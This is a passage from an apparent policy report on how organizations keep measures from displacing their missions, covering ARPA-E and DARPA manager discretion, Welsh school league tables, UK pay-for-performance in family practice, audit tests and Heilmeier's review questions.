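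ARPA-E hires people to take risks, but the evidence on discretion inside ordinary grant agencies is less favorable. In a 2020 paper, the economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied NIH's postdoctoral fellowships. Expert panels score the applicants, and program staff and institute leaders can then depart from the panels' ranking. Ginther and Heggeness found that the panels' recommendations predicted good science and a later independent research career better than the staff's discretion did.

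This is the best evidence against the idea that officials generally choose better than reviewers, but it tests only part of the ARPA model. The NIH staff had not designed a program around a problem and could not steer the fellows afterwards. The test may also favor the judgment of panels, because independence at NIH usually means winning one's own grant from another panel. Even so, an organization that gives its staff a veto over reviewers and changes nothing else should expect results closer to NIH's than to ARPA-E's.

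From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the other large US funder of basic research, let staff award small, short grants without outside review through its program of Small Grants for Exploratory Research. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter on research funding, staff could commit up to 5% of the agency's funds this way but used only about 0.6%. An evaluation based on citations, interviews with experts and a survey judged the program highly successful at producing transformative results. However, staff may have saved the grants for the proposals they thought most likely to succeed, so the evaluation doesn't show what eight times as many grants would have achieved.

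NSF replaced the program in 2009 with two others, one for urgent research and one for untested ideas. By 2014 the grants for untested ideas amounted to a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, and in 2021 staff awarded fewer of them than in any year since that program had fully started. Officials told *Science* that program officers were uncomfortable without outside reviewers. The Good Science Project attributes this to the fact that nobody at NSF now wants to be seen opposing peer review. Staff may hold back if they merely imagine a colleague asking whether people in the field might be skeptical.

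NSF staff hardly used their discretion, while ARPA-E's program directors used theirs on about half of their projects. A plausible reason is that ARPA-E's leaders expected them to. The National Academies' committee heard repeatedly about a norm of "constructive confrontation," in which staff attack one another's ideas without fear of reprisal, and all program directors had to be in the office together twice a month. An official who has already defended an idea against colleagues is better placed to defend it against a reviewer's low score. The Good Science Project advises agency leaders to tell staff that they are both allowed and expected to make grants without peer review.

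### Managers and their former employers

A manager who comes from industry or a university will often receive proposals from former colleagues. ARPA-E passes a proposal to another director when there is a conflict of interest. But managers hired from the field are supposed to bring inside knowledge, and strictly barring them from handling proposals from former employers would waste some of it. Li's study of NIH committees found that closeness to applicants brought both better information and favoritism, and that the benefit of the information slightly outweighed the harm of the favoritism.

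Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a draft they mark as preliminary. They obtained data on DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 through freedom-of-information requests and collected managers' biographies by hand. They count a grantee as connected if the program manager once worked or studied there. Depending on the period, connected grantees received an average of $16 million to $20 million each, while the others received $3 million to $5 million.

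Grantees connected to their program manager had more patents, and more citations to those patents, three years after funding began. Favoritism would predict that they did worse with the money. The advantage was about as large when Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed for each grantee's earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding, so managers don't seem to have been just picking firms with good records. The same firms had no such advantage when they won money in programs whose managers had no connection to them. The effect was strongest for private companies, which tend to be smaller and newer, and where inside knowledge should matter most.

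These results are weaker than they look. Connected grantees received more money, and more money usually pays for more patents. Managers also design their programs, so one who knows what a former employer is working on could, even unintentionally, write a program that suits it, and the firm would then patent in that area regardless of who funded the work. Ebrahimi and colleagues had to match patents to projects by industry codes, which they had for only 4,478 of their 8,139 observations. They also checked later military contracts, since patents may not capture what DARPA is meant to achieve, but a firm with connections in the defense establishment may be good at winning those too. The draft's evidence makes simple cronyism a less likely explanation but doesn't settle how much managers' inside knowledge is worth.

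### What counts as success, and who answers for it

Almost every result so far judges this remedy for misleading measures by counting papers, patents or new companies. Goldstein and Kearney call their own measures "highly imperfect indicators." ARPA-E's mission is to cut energy imports, reduce greenhouse gas emissions and improve energy efficiency, and a successful battery project may take decades to affect any of these. A few huge successes could also outweigh all the failures, so the average project is a poor guide to the agency's value.

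These measures are harmless while researchers use them to learn how the agency works, but they start to matter when the agency has to defend its budget. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein argues that comparisons of startups matter politically because the agency's opponents assume that high-risk projects will do worse. A study she co-wrote in *Nature Energy* had found that startups with ARPA-E funding were more innovative than others, though they may still have lacked investment. ARPA-E objected that the study had missed startups that grew out of university research it had sponsored. Both sides had sensible arguments about how to count startups. But if Congress began to set the budget by the results, program directors would have good reason to prefer projects that lead to startups. They would then use their discretion, which was supposed to keep the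 agency focused on energy, to raise the number of startups.

Accountability for individual decisions is weak because projects often outlast the term of the program director who chose them. A director may spend 18 months designing a program, and its projects typically last three years, so they finish at least 18 months after a three-year term ends. By then the director has left, unless the agency renewed the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a program's failure need not affect its director's next job. Reputation provides some discipline, because good managers often go on to prominent posts, but their reputations form long before a product such as a battery reaches the market.

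ARPA-E's program directors already have to justify their selections to the agency's leaders. Long-term records of forecasts would be as useful for directors as for reviewers, especially if they included the reasons for each change a director makes to a milestone. The records would also preserve knowledge that an agency otherwise loses to turnover every few years.

Researchers bear a different burden, because the model depends on them telling program managers about unpublished ideas. Azoulay and colleagues warn that researchers will stop sharing these ideas with an agency that handles them carelessly.

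The hardest limit on the model is that it suits only some missions. Azoulay and colleagues hold that it works best for a technology that exists but is still new and has plenty of room to improve, in a field where private firms struggle to take inventions to market. The mission also needs "quantifiable goals and sub-goals with trackable progress metrics." They doubt that the model would suit NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. The same doubt seems to apply to making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

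The condition set by Azoulay and colleagues is awkward for a remedy against misplaced measures. A battery manager can drop a bad milestone because the battery's price and performance will soon show whether the new one is better. Without such a check, the manager's opinion becomes the only test of progress, and a manager who is sincerely wrong could stay wrong for a whole term. The condition may be too strict, since DARPA relied more on choosing good people than on milestones in its looser periods, but those are also the periods that nobody has properly evaluated.

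### Political appointees and expert discretion

The case for letting a program manager overrule reviewers is not a general case for letting officials decide, as the current American dispute over federal grants shows. The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), proposed on May 29, would introduce political review of grants and keep peer review only as advice. According to a summary by the American Council on Education (2026), political appointees would review each call for proposals as well as the awards, and would have to ensure that awards are "consistent with applicable law, Federal agency priorities, and the national interest."

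Formally, this resembles ARPA-E, where outside reviews are also only advice and an official can stop a project. It differs in what the official knows and why a project ends.

| | ARPA-E program director | Senior appointee under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical expert in the program's field | Responsible for many fields at once |
| Number of projects | One program, often about ten projects | Discretionary awards across the agency |
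| Role of outside reviews | Advice | Advice |
| Usual reason to end a project | Poor technical progress | A change in priorities is enough |

IFP counts both DARPA's program managers and peer reviewers as experts whose judgment should inform what the government funds. It objects to the rule's review by appointees and to its termination clause, which would let agencies cancel a grant at any time, without compensation, even when the recipient is performing well. The law firm Akin Gump also notes in its analysis, *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*, that a program could lose its funding partway through for failing to match the administration's priorities.

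An ARPA-E team that fears losing its funding can protect itself by making progress or by persuading a director that a failure was informative. But good research doesn't protect a team that could lose its funding after an election, so that team has a reason to choose short projects or topics that every administration will like. IFP expects this risk to fall hardest on ambitious long-term work.

The case for the rule is that elected leaders should control how agencies spend public money, and that unaccountable officials can drift from the public's aims. The concern is fair, since weak accountability is a flaw of the ARPA model. But elected leaders already have a say at ARPA-E. Congress wrote its mission into law and sets its budget, and its director reports to a member of the cabinet. Elected officials are well placed to choose a mission such as reducing energy imports, but not to judge which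 of 74 battery proposals would serve it.

Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported in July that the proposal had drawn almost half a million responses and threats of litigation. IFP predicts that with so many grants and so few senior appointees, the review will become either a bottleneck or a rubber stamp. An appointee with a thousand awards to review could also look for a shortcut, such as searching the abstracts for approved or forbidden words. Applicants would soon learn the words, and the government would have replaced expert judgment with another measure that people could game.

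## Measuring without attaching rewards

If Campbell was right that stakes corrupt measures, an organization could prevent the corruption by keeping its measures and not rewarding anyone for them. Managers would still use the numbers to find out what is happening (diagnostic use), but nobody would gain by raising one. Rewards also make people work, though, so the mission might lose more from reduced effort than it gains from honesty. Economists have worked out when the gain is larger than the loss, and British governments have tried removing the stakes from measures of schools and family doctors.

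### Work with a part nobody can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output well. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage.

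Both sides could be right. Suppose a teacher divides the week between basic skills, which the test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't, and that

value of the work = √(hours on basic skills × hours on reasoning)

The formula multiplies the hours spent on basic skills by the hours spent on reasoning, so neither can replace the other, and a teacher who spends no time on reasoning produces nothing of value. On a fixed wage, the teacher works 40 hours and is willing to divide them as the school asks. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works 50 hours but spends most of them on basic skills.

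| | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus, with a large shift | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Bonus, with a smaller shift | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Bonus, with no shift | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With the large shift, the teacher works ten hours longer and spends more than twice as much time on the tested skills, but the work is worth a quarter less. The bonus neither helps nor hurts if the teacher keeps 10 of the 50 hours for reasoning, and it helps if the teacher keeps more. So whether to remove a bonus depends on how much effort it adds and how much it shifts toward what is tested, and both have to be estimated from evidence.

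In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, both parts of a job are equally tiring but only the measured part earns a bonus, so even a tiny bonus leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured part completely. If that part is indispensable, the work becomes worthless. A penalty for high scores would be no better, because the worker would then abandon the measured part. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

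This result depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time however the employer prefers. An employer whose staff would do nothing without a bonus gets no benefit from a fixed wage. The result also weakens if the two parts of the job help each other. If children who read well are easier to teach to reason, a bonus for reading draws less time away from reasoning, and may even add to it.

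Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers alternatives to giving up bonuses. An employer can divide the job, giving one person the easily measured work and a strong bonus, and another the rest on a fixed wage. It can also check the harder-to-measure work directly. They use this to explain why builders of commercial property often have contracts with explicit rewards or penalties for finishing on time, while home remodelers seldom do. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, so they will catch a builder who rushes. A homeowner has little way to enforce courtesy, care or helpful advice, and a deadline bonus would put all three at risk.

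### Welsh schools without league tables

Wales removed the stakes from schools' exam results by ending their public comparison, but it kept collecting the results. From 1992 the government published exam results for secondary schools in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. They usually ranked schools by the share of pupils with at least five good passes at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing the tables. Welsh pupils still sat the exams, inspectors still visited, and local authorities still discussed each school's weaknesses with it using its results.

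Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones and compared the change in pupils' total scores in each group. Each point in the total score is one grade in one subject. The average rose from 38.6 to 42.2 in Wales and from 38.7 to 44.5 in England, so Welsh schools improved by 2.2 points less. After adjusting for pupils' test results at 14, poverty, spending and other differences, Burgess and colleagues estimated the reduction at 1.92 grades per pupil per year. The summary of the journal version (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) describes this reduction as "relative to England."

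The loss was concentrated in weaker schools. It was about 3.2 grades among schools whose pupils had the lowest scores at 14, and too small to distinguish from zero in the top quarter. Schools at the top of the tables already had good local reputations and more applicants than places, so they had little to gain or lose from publication. The loss was no larger where schools had many competitors nearby, so Burgess and colleagues think the tables more likely worked through public embarrassment than by letting parents avoid bad schools.

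People disagree about whether the loss is large. *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, Research in Public Policy, 2011) compared it to raising class sizes from 30 pupils to 38. In 2024 the Institute for Fiscal Studies described the same finding as a small negative effect. The loss is about 0.09 standard deviations of pupils' scores, which is modest for one pupil but a lot for a policy that costs almost nothing.

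It is harder to say whether pupils learned less. Burgess and colleagues tested for gaming by comparing the share of pupils with five good passes, which determined newspaper rankings, with the average total score, which did not. Both fell by about the same amount relative to England, so English schools were not just getting borderline pupils to five good passes. But both measures come from the same exams, so coaching for those exams would raise both.

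A more specific worry is that vocational courses that counted as equivalent to GCSEs explain the estimated loss in Wales. IFS notes that in England in the 2000s these courses brought pupils fairly weak benefits. In 2006 they supplied 4.3% of a typical English pupil's points, about as much as the whole estimated loss. Welsh schools used such courses too, so only the difference between the countries matters, and the Welsh data did not separate types of qualification. Burgess and colleagues point out that the courses mattered mainly for the weakest pupils, while the loss also appeared in schools with fairly strong pupils. The courses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain part of it.

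The journalist Warwick Mansell made two objections in Tes' *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* (2010). First, England also had data-driven inspections, performance pay and direct government pressure on schools, any of which could have raised its results. Second, a study of exam scores cannot show that schools got better in general, although the university had announced it under the headline *Naming and shaming schools works*. Burgess and colleagues had already conceded the second point in their paper, writing that they could say nothing about schools' broader aims or teachers' morale.

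Burgess answered with results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that he argued schools cannot prepare for. If Welsh schools had used their freedom to teach more broadly, their pupils' scores should not have fallen, but Wales scored worse in reading, maths and science in 2009 than in 2006 and fell further behind the rest of the UK. Such a test is the right kind of check, but the evidence here is weak because the fall he cited began five years after the tables ended, and many other things could have caused it.

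In a 2016 critique, Harvey Goldstein and George Leckie, statisticians at the same university whom the 2010 paper thanks for comments, argued that Wales had also moved away from national tests at younger ages. Welsh teenagers may therefore have done worse at GCSE because they had less practice at sitting exams, whether or not anyone published the results.

Burgess and colleagues do not seem to have answered this critique directly, but their earlier figures offer some evidence against it. Wales stopped external testing at age 11 in 2005 and at 14 in 2006, so only the study's last year group, which took its GCSEs in 2008, missed the tests at 14. If missing tests were the main cause, the gap should have been widest in that year, but it narrowed from 3.9 grades in 2006 to 2.0 in 2008. Schools could have eased off before the tests formally ended, so the critique still has some force, but the timing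 makes the league tables more likely to be the main cause.

The Welsh government took the finding seriously and announced in 2011 that it would publish school results again. A new system followed that December. The University of Bristol's *Raising attainment in schools* quotes David Reynolds, a government adviser, calling the research "quite seminal" for this decision. The university wrote that account for the Research Excellence Framework, which rewards evidence of influence on policy, so it had an incentive to find such evidence.

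Wales has since reversed the policy. The government ended its system for categorizing schools, replaced it with self-evaluation, and said that mixing pupil assessment with school accountability had produced "unintended consequences in the classroom" (Welsh Government, 2022). But since removing the stakes from its measures, Wales has made little public use of them for diagnosis. Pupils aged 7 to 14 have taken literacy and numeracy tests since 2013, but IFS found that the government has rarely published the results in a form that shows whether skills are rising or falling.

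### Family doctors after the payments stopped

In the second British case, the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors' practices in 2004 for their results on more than 150 measures, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure was under control. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, at first provided 20 to 25% of a practice's income, far more than most similar schemes elsewhere.

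*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined figures from 11 studies of what happened when payments began and ended. It compared each measure with the level it would have reached if its earlier trend had continued. The table shows the median difference in percentage points.

| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
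| Payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The gains had almost vanished by the third year, partly because care was already improving before 2004. Doctors had new national guidelines, and some measures were too close to 100% to rise much. The comparison may therefore understate what the payments achieved. The falls are easier to interpret because the numbers were steady before the payments ended. They look larger than the gains partly because they involve different measures. For 14 groups of similar measures with data on both, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median fall was 3.9.

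In 2014 the health service stopped paying for 40 measures, and in 2016 Scotland abolished the scheme. According to *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK*, most of the money from the 2014 change, and the Scottish funding, went into the fee that practices receive for each registered patient. Practices therefore kept most of the income, but it no longer depended on those measures. This makes the changes a better test of removing rewards than a budget cut would have been.

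*Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 English general practices with more than 20 million patients. Results fell on all 12 measures studied that had lost their payments and barely changed on six that had kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland, which had abolished the payments, with England, where they continued. One year after the abolition, results on 12 of 16 measures had fallen significantly relative to England, and after three years 10 were still lower.

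The falls varied enormously, and much of the variation follows how each result gets into a patient's record.

| Measure | How the result gets into the record | Fall, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure | Staff enter that they gave it | 62.3 after one year | Minchin and colleagues |
| Care plan for people with serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | 40.2 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
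| Foot checks for people with diabetes | Staff tick a box | 22.8 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
| Blood pressure control in heart disease | Staff take a reading and enter it | 12.8 after three years | Morales and colleagues |
| Thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid | The laboratory result updates it automatically | 12.1 after one year | Minchin and colleagues |
| Cholesterol control in heart disease | The laboratory result updates it automatically | 10.7 after one year | Minchin and colleagues |
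| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart disease | Staff record that the patient takes them | No significant fall after three years | Morales and colleagues |

Within a year, six in ten patients with high blood pressure were no longer recorded as getting advice about diet and exercise. Doctors probably just stopped ticking the box, and some had probably been ticking it for very brief conversations. The 12-point fall in thyroid testing is more serious because tests appear in the record whether or not the doctor notes them, so doctors really did order fewer. Minchin and colleagues also conclude that the decline was partly a change in recording and partly a change in care.

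Blood pressure is an intermediate case because the scheme counted patients with no recent reading as uncontrolled. Suppose a practice takes a reading from every patient and 85% are under control. If it then stops taking readings from a random 15% of its patients, the recorded rate falls to 0.85 × 85%, or about 72%, even though nobody's blood pressure has changed. That 13-point drop is the same size as the fall in Scotland for heart disease. Practices were not entirely honest in recording readings during the paid years either. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found the readings that counted for payment were systematically lower than those from other times of year, and were at the payment target.

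Missing readings still matter, since a doctor cannot treat high blood pressure without knowing about it. But Morales and colleagues found little change in the measures that recorded a treatment. Scottish heart patients kept taking their clot-preventing drugs, and after three years, flu vaccination rates were not significantly lower relative to England. Doctors appear to have cut back most on paperwork, somewhat on monitoring, and least on treatment.

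The scheme had stopped paying for eight measures earlier, in 2006, and a study found no decline in performance on them up to 2012. Morales and colleagues explain that seven of the eight were for steps such as taking a blood pressure reading, and practices still needed those readings to earn money for controlling blood pressure. An organization that drops a reward should therefore check whether another reward still covers the same work before it concludes that staff didn't need the one it dropped.

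The scheme also allows a rough test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fear that paid work drives out unpaid work. In one study, scores on the 19 unpaid measures were 1.9 points lower after three years than their trend predicted. Patients reported seeing the same doctor slightly less regularly, and many practice staff said in interviews that they paid less attention to patients' own concerns. These are signs of diverted effort, but unpaid work did not collapse as it does in the model. Many doctors evidently care about patients' health even when they aren't paid for it, and paid and unpaid work overlap, since a visit for a paid blood pressure check is also a chance to discuss other concerns.

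It is unclear from this evidence whether patients were better off with the payments. Emergency and other hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent fell by about 8% more than other admissions over the scheme's first three years, though other policies also aimed to reduce them. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than in comparable countries. Scotland abolished the payments to give doctors more time with patients, but using that time to listen to patients would not have improved any of the 16 measures.

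The missing records are a drawback of the remedy. Rewards give people a reason to distort a measure, but also a reason to fill it in. After the payments ended, the care-plan measure became nearly useless for diagnosing problems because an empty box could mean that the patient had no plan or that nobody had recorded one. The laboratory results stayed informative because recording them took no extra work. Organizations that want to measure without rewards should look for numbers that their work already produces.

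### Audit measures and inflated test scores

An organization that needs to attach rewards to a measure can check the results with an audit measure, which carries no rewards. For example, pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on any reasonable mathematics test, while gains from learning the habits of one test will mostly disappear on another. Dividing the gain on the audit measure by the gain on the rewarded one gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement is real.

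The best evidence comes from American schools, where many states attached rewards and penalties to their own tests while the federal government ran a separate one, the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The federal test covers a sample of pupils in each state, gives each pupil only some of the questions, and produces no results for individual pupils or schools, so teachers have almost nothing to gain by preparing for it.

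Kentucky introduced cash rewards for schools in the 1990s and used a test modeled partly on the national one. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain, while their scores on the national test did not rise. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times as large as gains on the national test. In Texas, researchers at RAND found in 2000 that the gap between white and minority pupils was closing quickly on the state's test but not on the national one.

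Brian Jacob's 2005 study examined Chicago's schools after the city began in 1996 to hold back pupils with low scores and put weak schools on probation. Scores on the city's test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better than before on a state test that carried no consequences. Jacob looked at individual questions and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder on test day. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies, and schools placed more children in special education.

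The effort Jacob describes is the basis of a common objection to audit measures, that pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. If they have never tried hard on the audit, their scores will be lower every year, but the change over time will still be accurate. Extra effort on the rewarded test raises that score without any extra learning, so the audit should not include it. The change measured by the audit becomes inaccurate only if pupils start to take the audit less seriously than they used to.

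Audit measures sometimes show that improvement is real. Burgess and colleagues summarize work by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob on No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that required every state to hold schools accountable for test scores. Dee and Jacob used the national assessment to compare states that already had such systems with states that adopted one because of the law. They found no effect on reading but a gain of 0.15 standard deviations in fourth-grade mathematics. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who used the same assessment, found that state systems raised scores only when they attached direct consequences to poor results. This is evidence against measuring without stakes in schools, and it is more convincing than the Welsh study because teachers had little reason to prepare for the national assessment.

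A good audit measure has to cover the same aim in a different form, since the same tricks would work on a test with similar questions. It should start before the stakes do, because otherwise there is no baseline, a problem that weakened Burgess's use of PISA. Someone who doesn't benefit from the result should collect it, and Ho and colleagues advise health services to evaluate payment schemes with independent measurements for this reason. The organization also has to decide in advance what it will do if the two measures disagree. Kentucky's schools could go on earning rewards for reading gains that the national test did not show.

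An audit measure also covers only what people can measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, it can show that a teacher drilled students on the test instead of teaching arithmetic, but not that the teacher stopped encouraging curiosity.

### Whether measuring alone causes surrogation

Removing stakes should discourage gaming, but if Harris and Tayler are right, some surrogation will remain. *Surrogation* (2018), a paper on the roles of measurement and mental effort, suggests why. Managers use measures largely because they make an abstract aim more concrete, and a concrete number is easier to think about than the aim itself. That would be true even if no one were paid for the number.

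Akinyele's experiment suggests that performance pay makes the problem worse, but it doesn't show that people on fixed pay avoided it. Such experiments also last about an hour, whereas a manager may look at the same chart every Monday for years. The effect of measurement alone could be much stronger or weaker in an office than in a laboratory.

The two British cases support different conclusions. Scottish practices kept reporting their numbers for three years after the payments ended, but the number of care plans on record fell sharply. If the doctors had come to believe that ticking a box was good care, they would presumably have kept ticking it. They seem to have understood all along that it was a condition of payment.

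In Cardiff, however, 12 of the 17 secondary schools still reported the share of pupils with five good passes on their websites or in their annual reports when Burgess and colleagues checked, years after the league tables had ended. That could be surrogation, but it could also be advertising, since the five schools that left the figure out had significantly lower results than the local average. Parents still chose schools, so the figure still had some stakes.

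The difference may come from how plausibly the measure describes the work. Few doctors would confuse a ticked box with a patient's recovery, but people can easily think of exam passes as the purpose of a school. If so, an organization that gives up rewards should worry most about the measures that describe its work best. Displaying a number less often would probably help. Showing it next to others that sometimes conflict with it probably would too, since Choi and colleagues found less surrogation among people paid on several measures of one aim.

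### How diagnostic measures acquire stakes

A measure without stakes may acquire them. Once it exists, someone with authority will want to use it to compare people or offices, and the comparison gives those being compared a reason to look good. England's phonics check is a clear example, even though it never involved a bonus.

The government introduced the check in 2012 to find children who need extra help with reading. Each child of five or six reads 40 words aloud to a teacher, half of them invented so that the child has to sound them out instead of remembering them. Children who score below the pass mark get support and retake the check the following year. In principle a teacher has every reason to report a low score accurately, because it brings the child help.

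But schools also had to send in their results. The government published national and local figures, and inspectors could see how each school had done. In the first two years, teachers knew beforehand that the pass mark was 32, and far more children scored exactly 32 than 31. Reading ability doesn't jump at one mark, so teachers were probably accepting doubtful words from borderline children, some out of kindness and some with the school's figures in mind. As a result, some of the children the check was meant to find did not get the help.

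From 2014 the government withheld the pass mark until the checks were over, but it kept choosing 32, so teachers could soon guess it. Many schools also changed how they taught phonics, and some had children practice reading invented words. In 2015, a government-commissioned evaluation by the National Foundation for Educational Research reported no clear evidence that the check had improved children's literacy.

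The check may still be worth having. IFS considers tests of this kind a useful source of data on English pupils' skills and suggests that Wales adopt a phonics check too, arguing that publishing more data would not have to bring back league tables. That is true as long as the government does not rank schools, but experience in England suggests that inspectors' access to the results is enough to put pressure on teachers, even when newspapers don't publish them.

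A promise not to use a measure for rewards is weak protection, because the next minister or director can break it. Designing the measure so that it can't rank anyone is stronger. The American national assessment tests too few children in any one school to measure that school's performance, so officials could not use it to punish a teacher. But the teacher learns nothing from it either. A government could get both benefits by separating the two uses. Each school would give the phonics check to all its pupils and keep the scores to decide who needs help, while outside examiners would test a small national sample to find out whether reading is improving. The government could no longer see from the scores which schools are failing, and would have to send inspectors to listen to children read.

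## Regular reviews of the work against the mission

An inspector who listens to a child read can tell whether the teaching worked without a score. Few organizations can observe their results that directly, but they can schedule reviews to compare their work with their mission. The other remedies leave things such as a set of measures, a panel's tastes or a manager's opinion in place for years, and a review gives the organization a chance to notice when these have drifted from the mission. Reviews take little effort, but people can easily treat them as a formality.

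### How a mission review works

Suppose a charity teaches adults to read and reports how many of them finish its course. Its review would have four steps.

1. Restate the mission without naming a measure. The charity might say that it wants adults who couldn't read to be able to read the letters, forms and medicine labels they deal with. If the staff can only say "more people finishing the course," they have already found a problem. Manheim considers confusion about goals a key cause of surrogation.

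2. List what the measures show and what they miss. The charity's count shows how many students stayed to the end. It misses whether they can still read a year later, and it misses everyone who was too embarrassed to enroll.

3. Ask what would raise the measures without serving the mission. The charity could enroll people who already read fairly well, shorten the course, or pass everybody. Manheim recommends this exercise when someone first proposes a measure, and calls it "pre-gaming." He compares it to a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. In a review, the staff should also ask which of these things are already happening.

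4. Keep, change or stop. The charity might keep its count, phone a random sample of former students after a year and ask them to read a short letter aloud, and close a Saturday class whose students could all read when they arrived. The reviewers write down the decision and the reasons for it, including when they decide to change nothing, so that the next review can check whether the reasons held up.

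Reviews work better when they start with the mission, because people who start with the figures tend to spend the meeting explaining why a number went down and never discuss whether it was the right number to track.

### Heilmeier's questions

The questions that George Heilmeier wrote for new research programs as DARPA's director also work well as a template for reviews. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* describes how the agency still uses them to assess every proposed program, and ARPA-H (2024), a newer US agency that applies DARPA's approach to health, has put them on a form of its own. Shortridge (2024) lists all eight. In slightly different words, they are:

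1. What are you trying to do, explained without any jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

"Who cares?" is the most useful of these questions against goal displacement, because a measure is not a proper answer to it. A battery researcher might cite ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour for storage. That answers the question about exams but doesn't explain why the target matters. A better answer is that a city could run on solar power at night. A battery that met the cost target but soon wore out would not achieve that.

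DARPA asks Heilmeier's questions before a program starts. Reviewers can ask them again every year or two and compare the answers. If the answer to "who cares?" has changed, the team may have learned something important, or it may be describing whatever it is good at. Asking the questions doesn't by itself free a program from its measures, since DARPA under Heilmeier also relied heavily on go/no-go milestones. Agencies have used the questions for fifty years, which shows that managers find them helpful but not that they lead to better research.

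### Who makes the decision

Choi and colleagues tested which parts of selecting a strategy make managers less likely to confuse it with its measures, an error called surrogation. Managers who took part in the choice surrogated less. Deliberating, or weighing the options, did not reduce surrogation, though the researchers had expected it to. Choi and colleagues conclude that involvement in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient, which is a strong claim to rest on one line of accounting experiments.

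If Choi and colleagues are right, a review that produces only a good discussion will do little for the people who attended it. Tayler and his co-author make a similar point to managers in *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, where they say that briefings and posters about the strategy are not enough and that staff have to help develop it. A review should therefore give the people who do the work a real vote on some of what gets kept, changed or stopped. Akinyele describes the finding as one about choosing measures, but Choi and colleagues studied the choice of the strategy itself, so letting staff pick between two survey questions may not have the same effect.

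The experiments also didn't test whether managers were willing to give up a strategy they had chosen, as a review sometimes requires.

### Letting managers revise their measures

In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Wang, Cheng and Chang describe an experiment in which participants made decisions about investing in new products. The researchers varied how much freedom managers had to revise their measures and how quickly the business environment was changing. Freedom to revise measures significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing faster and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

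In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, Wang, Cheng and Chang explain their reasoning using a car maker that judges its innovation by counting the new features on each model. If its managers notice that customers now care more about after-sales service, they can add a measure of that. The three think much of the benefit comes from simply inviting managers to review the measures, because asking whether a measure is still appropriate reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different things.

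Brain scans provide some support for the idea that reviews help by making people stop and think. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, researchers recorded people's brain activity as they processed phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. More brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be less prone to the mistake.

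Managers who can revise their own measures may choose ones that flatter them. The experiment dealt with honest confusion rather than deliberate gaming, which this freedom would make easier. An organization can reduce the risk by letting staff propose changes and having someone outside the program approve them. In a stable business, it may be better to leave the measures alone, since the benefit of revising them is doubtful.

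### Explanations that the boss will read

Most reviews start with a report, and Bentley's chess experiment suggests what it should include besides numbers. A simple measure of who is winning at chess is the material count, which considers only the pieces left on the board. The score from a chess program that also considers the pieces' positions is a much better measure. Bentley describes how he used the difference between the two in an article he co-wrote for Strategic Finance.

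Experienced players acted as employees. In each of three rounds, they studied ten unfinished games, bet on white or black, and wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In the first and last rounds they bet for themselves. In the middle round they bet on behalf of a boss, who split a bonus among four employees. The boss could see the material counts and the bets, but not the boards, the program's scores or the results. One group of employees knew the boss would also read their explanations, and the other knew the boss wouldn't.

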